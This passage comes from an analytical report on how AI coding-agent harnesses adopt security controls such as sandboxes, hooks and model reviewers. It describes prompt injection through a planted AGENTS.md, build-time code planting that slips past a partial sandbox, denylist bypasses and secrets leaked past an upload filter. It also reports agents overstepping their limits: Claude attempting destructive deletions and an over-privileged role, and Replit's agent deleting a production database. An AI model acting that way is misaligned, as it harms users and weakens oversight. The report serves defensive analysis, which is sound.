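The concern among Pi's developers that users would mistake a partial sandbox for a complete one does apply to Zed. Zed's sandbox covers the terminal and the web fetcher but not the file editor or MCP servers. An agent could use the file editor to change a Rust project so that harmful code runs when the developer next builds the project in an ordinary terminal. Zed publishes a list of such gaps, which helps users who read it.

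Cost is clearly an obstacle, but the evidence doesn't show that it determines which controls these projects adopt. Their maintainers' view of what users should handle themselves seems at least as important.

### What harnesses copy from each other

Barbaste and colleagues examined the same eight harnesses in April and July, about ninety days apart. Between the two examinations, Codex adopted the names of Claude Code's hooks, such as `PreToolUse` and `SubagentStop`. It also gained a model reviewer, which Claude Code already had. Read-only planning modes spread from two to all four of the harnesses made by model companies. In Hermes's code, the developers credit Codex with the idea for their optional reviewer.

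Some of the spread the researchers report comes from studying more harnesses. They found snapshots that let a user undo an agent's changes in one harness in April and in three in July, but two of those three, OpenCode and Hermes, weren't in the April sample and may already have had the feature. The researchers had only the version of Claude Code's source that leaked in March, so they could detect features copied from Claude Code into other harnesses, but not features copied into it.

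The hook names and the credit in Hermes's code are direct evidence of copying. The evidence that OpenAI copied Codex's reviewer from auto mode is mostly timing, since the reviewer was released a month later. Codex users were also tired of prompts, so OpenAI's engineers could have arrived at the same solution independently.

Makers may also copy a rival's interface to win its customers, whether or not the copying makes agents safer. Codex can import a user's sessions and settings from Claude Code, and its hook names match Claude Code's, which makes scripts easier to move.

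Sandboxes spread much less over the same period. Codex CLI and Gemini CLI were the two harnesses with cross-platform sandboxes in April, and they were still the main examples in July, although anyone may reuse their code. A sandbox is much harder to copy than a hook name because it has to work with everything the harness runs. Databricks had this problem with Omnigent, a program that controls other companies' harnesses. Omnigent has its own sandbox for three operating systems but still relies on Codex's sandbox when it runs Codex.

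Imitation helps explain how quickly a control spreads once one popular tool has it, but not why the first tool adopted it or why no tool has yet adopted trust labels.

### Research designs that don't fit a coding agent

Some research designs need things that a coding agent can't supply. CaMeL needs a plan before any model reads the code, and FIDES needs labels that ordinary shell output doesn't have. Wang and colleagues add that such designs often don't suit users either. Trust labels require people to think about where each piece of data came from, which isn't how most users think about their work. Writing policies in a formal language is too hard for most users, and automatic rule-writing is incomplete. Wang and colleagues cite AgentSpec, whose language model produced only 71 percent of the rules it should have.

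This explanation works well for CaMeL and FIDES but poorly for CapScope, Twin Agent and ActPlane, which all work with coding agents. If fit were the only obstacle, at least one of the thirteen open tools might be expected to offer a similar control.

These three designs may be too new to have been adopted, since they all date from 2026 and makers would need time to test them and build them in. Newness can't explain every case, because Willison proposed the two-model design in 2023 and harnesses still let sub-agents report in free text. Poor fit is a more convincing explanation for that design, since a strict version fixed no bugs in Hu and colleagues' test.

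Comparing coding agents with narrower agents, such as invoice assistants, could help separate the two explanations, because labels and fixed plans are more practical for narrow tasks. If developers of narrow agents use these controls and developers of coding agents don't, the difference is probably due to how well the controls fit the work. Wang and colleagues' sample doesn't allow this comparison, because the products they name, including Claude Code, Cursor, Devin and Manus, do broad, open-ended work.

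### Research on separate defences

Makers might also hesitate to adopt a control because nobody has shown them which design works best. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers from 2023 to 2026 on the boundary between an agent and the machine it runs on. Rashidi checked each paper's title, authors and main claim against its abstract page, then sorted the papers into 17 categories by main mechanism. Access control and tests of whether agents can escape or misuse their environment were the largest categories, with six papers each, and isolation had five.

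Reading across the categories, Rashidi found five gaps:

- None of the isolation and access-control papers tests both kinds of defence on a shared benchmark, so readers can't tell whether one could replace the other.
- Designers don't retest their defences with bypasses that other researchers have already found. One system, ShellSieve, has a language model invent ways around a denylist and then tries them in a sandbox. Depending on the type of bypass, 69.0 to 98.6 percent of 1,709 denylists from GitHub were vulnerable.
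- Researchers study files and web pages that change after a check separately from MCP tools that misdescribe themselves, although both attacks exploit a check that nobody repeats.
- Designers of enforcement systems assume that whoever writes the policy gets it right.
- No access-control paper deals with an agent that goes beyond its task using rights it legitimately has.

Rashidi's search wasn't exhaustive, and Rashidi acknowledges that missing citations are indirect evidence. The review also excluded papers that defend against prompt injection only at the level of text. Its bibliography omits Progent, CaMeL and FIDES, all of which researchers tested on AgentDojo. Hu and colleagues ran CaMeL and their own design on the same tasks. Research on injection is therefore less divided than Rashidi's sample suggests.

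Researchers have since begun to fill the first of these gaps. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) tested several defences against the same 74 attacks, all of which succeeded on an undefended machine. A list of allowed commands, paths and hosts blocked 8, and a sandbox around each command blocked 18. The sandbox stopped writes outside the project and direct network connections, but programs inside it could still read files anywhere. The researchers were also testing their own design, so they had reason to choose attacks that ordinary defences miss.

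Singh and Srinivasa tested how defences work together. Their agent must upload a status report from a sandbox with no network access, so an upload program outside the sandbox sends approved requests on its behalf. This made uploads possible again, but the program also sent secrets that the agent had added to the report after following a planted instruction. They then had the program check for complete lines from the secret file. All the harmless uploads still worked, but two attacks got through by sending only the secret value instead of its whole line. A maker who had tested the sandbox and the upload program separately could easily have missed these leaks.

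Such results would help a maker choose, but it isn't clear that their absence kept any maker from adopting a control. Many harnesses have denylists despite the weaknesses that ShellSieve found. Anthropic and OpenAI released model reviewers after testing them mainly on their own data, before there were independent comparisons. Rashidi's review shows a pattern in research, but nobody has shown that this pattern affects what makers ship.

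### Models that need less protection

If a model almost never follows planted instructions, its maker has less reason to restrict it. In the Trajectory Labs comparison, attacks on Anthropic's models almost never succeeded, even with approvals bypassed. Trębacz and colleagues want people to eventually be able to trust agents with the same permissions as employees. They wrote in April that this was not yet possible, but might become possible as soon as late 2026.

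There are small signs that makers already rely more on their models' habits. Barbaste and colleagues found that Mistral had removed a "Never Commit" rule from Vibe's instructions, and that OpenAI had dropped a similar rule from its newest Codex prompts. The researchers suggest that models have learned such norms. But OpenAI replaced its rule with a software setting, which is a move toward enforcement rather than trust in the model.

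Anthropic turned on an additional reviewer for most users a month after that test, which also counts against this explanation. Better models may affect which controls developers choose more than how much control they apply. Trębacz and colleagues found that stronger models are better at judging both risk and what the user intended, so a model reviewer becomes more attractive with each new generation, while a sandbox doesn't improve in the same way.

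A harness that accepts any model can't base its defaults on the model most resistant to injection, because that resistance doesn't protect people who use other models. OpenCode and Pi work with models from many companies, including cheap ones that are more vulnerable to injection. In the Trajectory Labs comparison, injections succeeded far more often against GPT-5.6 Sol than against Anthropic's models, even though GPT-5.6 Sol was not a weak model.

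It doesn't prevent honest mistakes either. Anthropic describes an internal session in which Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of containers) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. In another, Claude needed read-only access to billing but tried to use a role with full administrative control. Anthropic mentions no attacker in either case, and auto mode blocked both actions.

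A model can be very good at ignoring instructions from third parties and still misjudge what its user wants. Rashidi describes a test of how often agents take actions the user didn't request, with 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. When the researchers removed a sentence from the prompt stating what the agent was authorised to do, Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions rose from zero to 17.1 percent.

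### Incidents and company administrators

Security flaws have led makers to repair existing controls. Rashidi confirmed two flaws in Claude Code that affected project trust, and Anthropic fixed both. Until version 1.0.111, the program could run code from an untrusted project before the user accepted the folder. Until version 2.0.65, a malicious repository could obtain data, including the user's Anthropic API keys, before the user confirmed trust. At the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin in May 2026, participants also demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The rules excluded attacks that needed an unsafe mode, so these flaws were in the protection that users are supposed to have.

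Specific incidents are harder to link to new controls or stricter defaults than to repairs of existing controls. In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a production database. Wang and colleagues trace the deletion to a sandbox that gave a development task write access to production. The incident shows why narrow limits matter, but it isn't evidence that other makers changed their defaults in response.

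Zed comes closer to making that connection. To explain its new default, Zed describes a pull request with a modified `AGENTS.md` that tells the agent to upload a secret key, and adds that such attacks have already happened. Real attacks therefore seem to have influenced the decision, but Zed also gives tedious prompts as a reason, and its account doesn't show which mattered more.

The influence of company administrators is easier to document. Concern for them slowed Anthropic's rollout of a new default in Claude Code. When Anthropic changed the default in August, it left the mode off by default for Enterprise customers and for people who use Claude Code through the API or a cloud provider, saying this would give administrators time to review the change. In October, it promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing their organisations' default.

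Administrators also want controls that an individual developer might never ask for. OpenAI (2026) says it sets requirements for Codex that its employees can't override, such as keeping the sandbox on. Codex can also export records of prompts, approval decisions, tool results and blocked connections, so when security software reports something odd, the security team can check what the employee had asked for. Such demand may help explain why half of the harnesses in Zhu and colleagues' census keep an audit log by default, even though a log doesn't block anything.

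Administrators sometimes choose the less restrictive option. Garner Health used the same kind of central settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees, partly to stop maintaining lists of allowed commands by hand.
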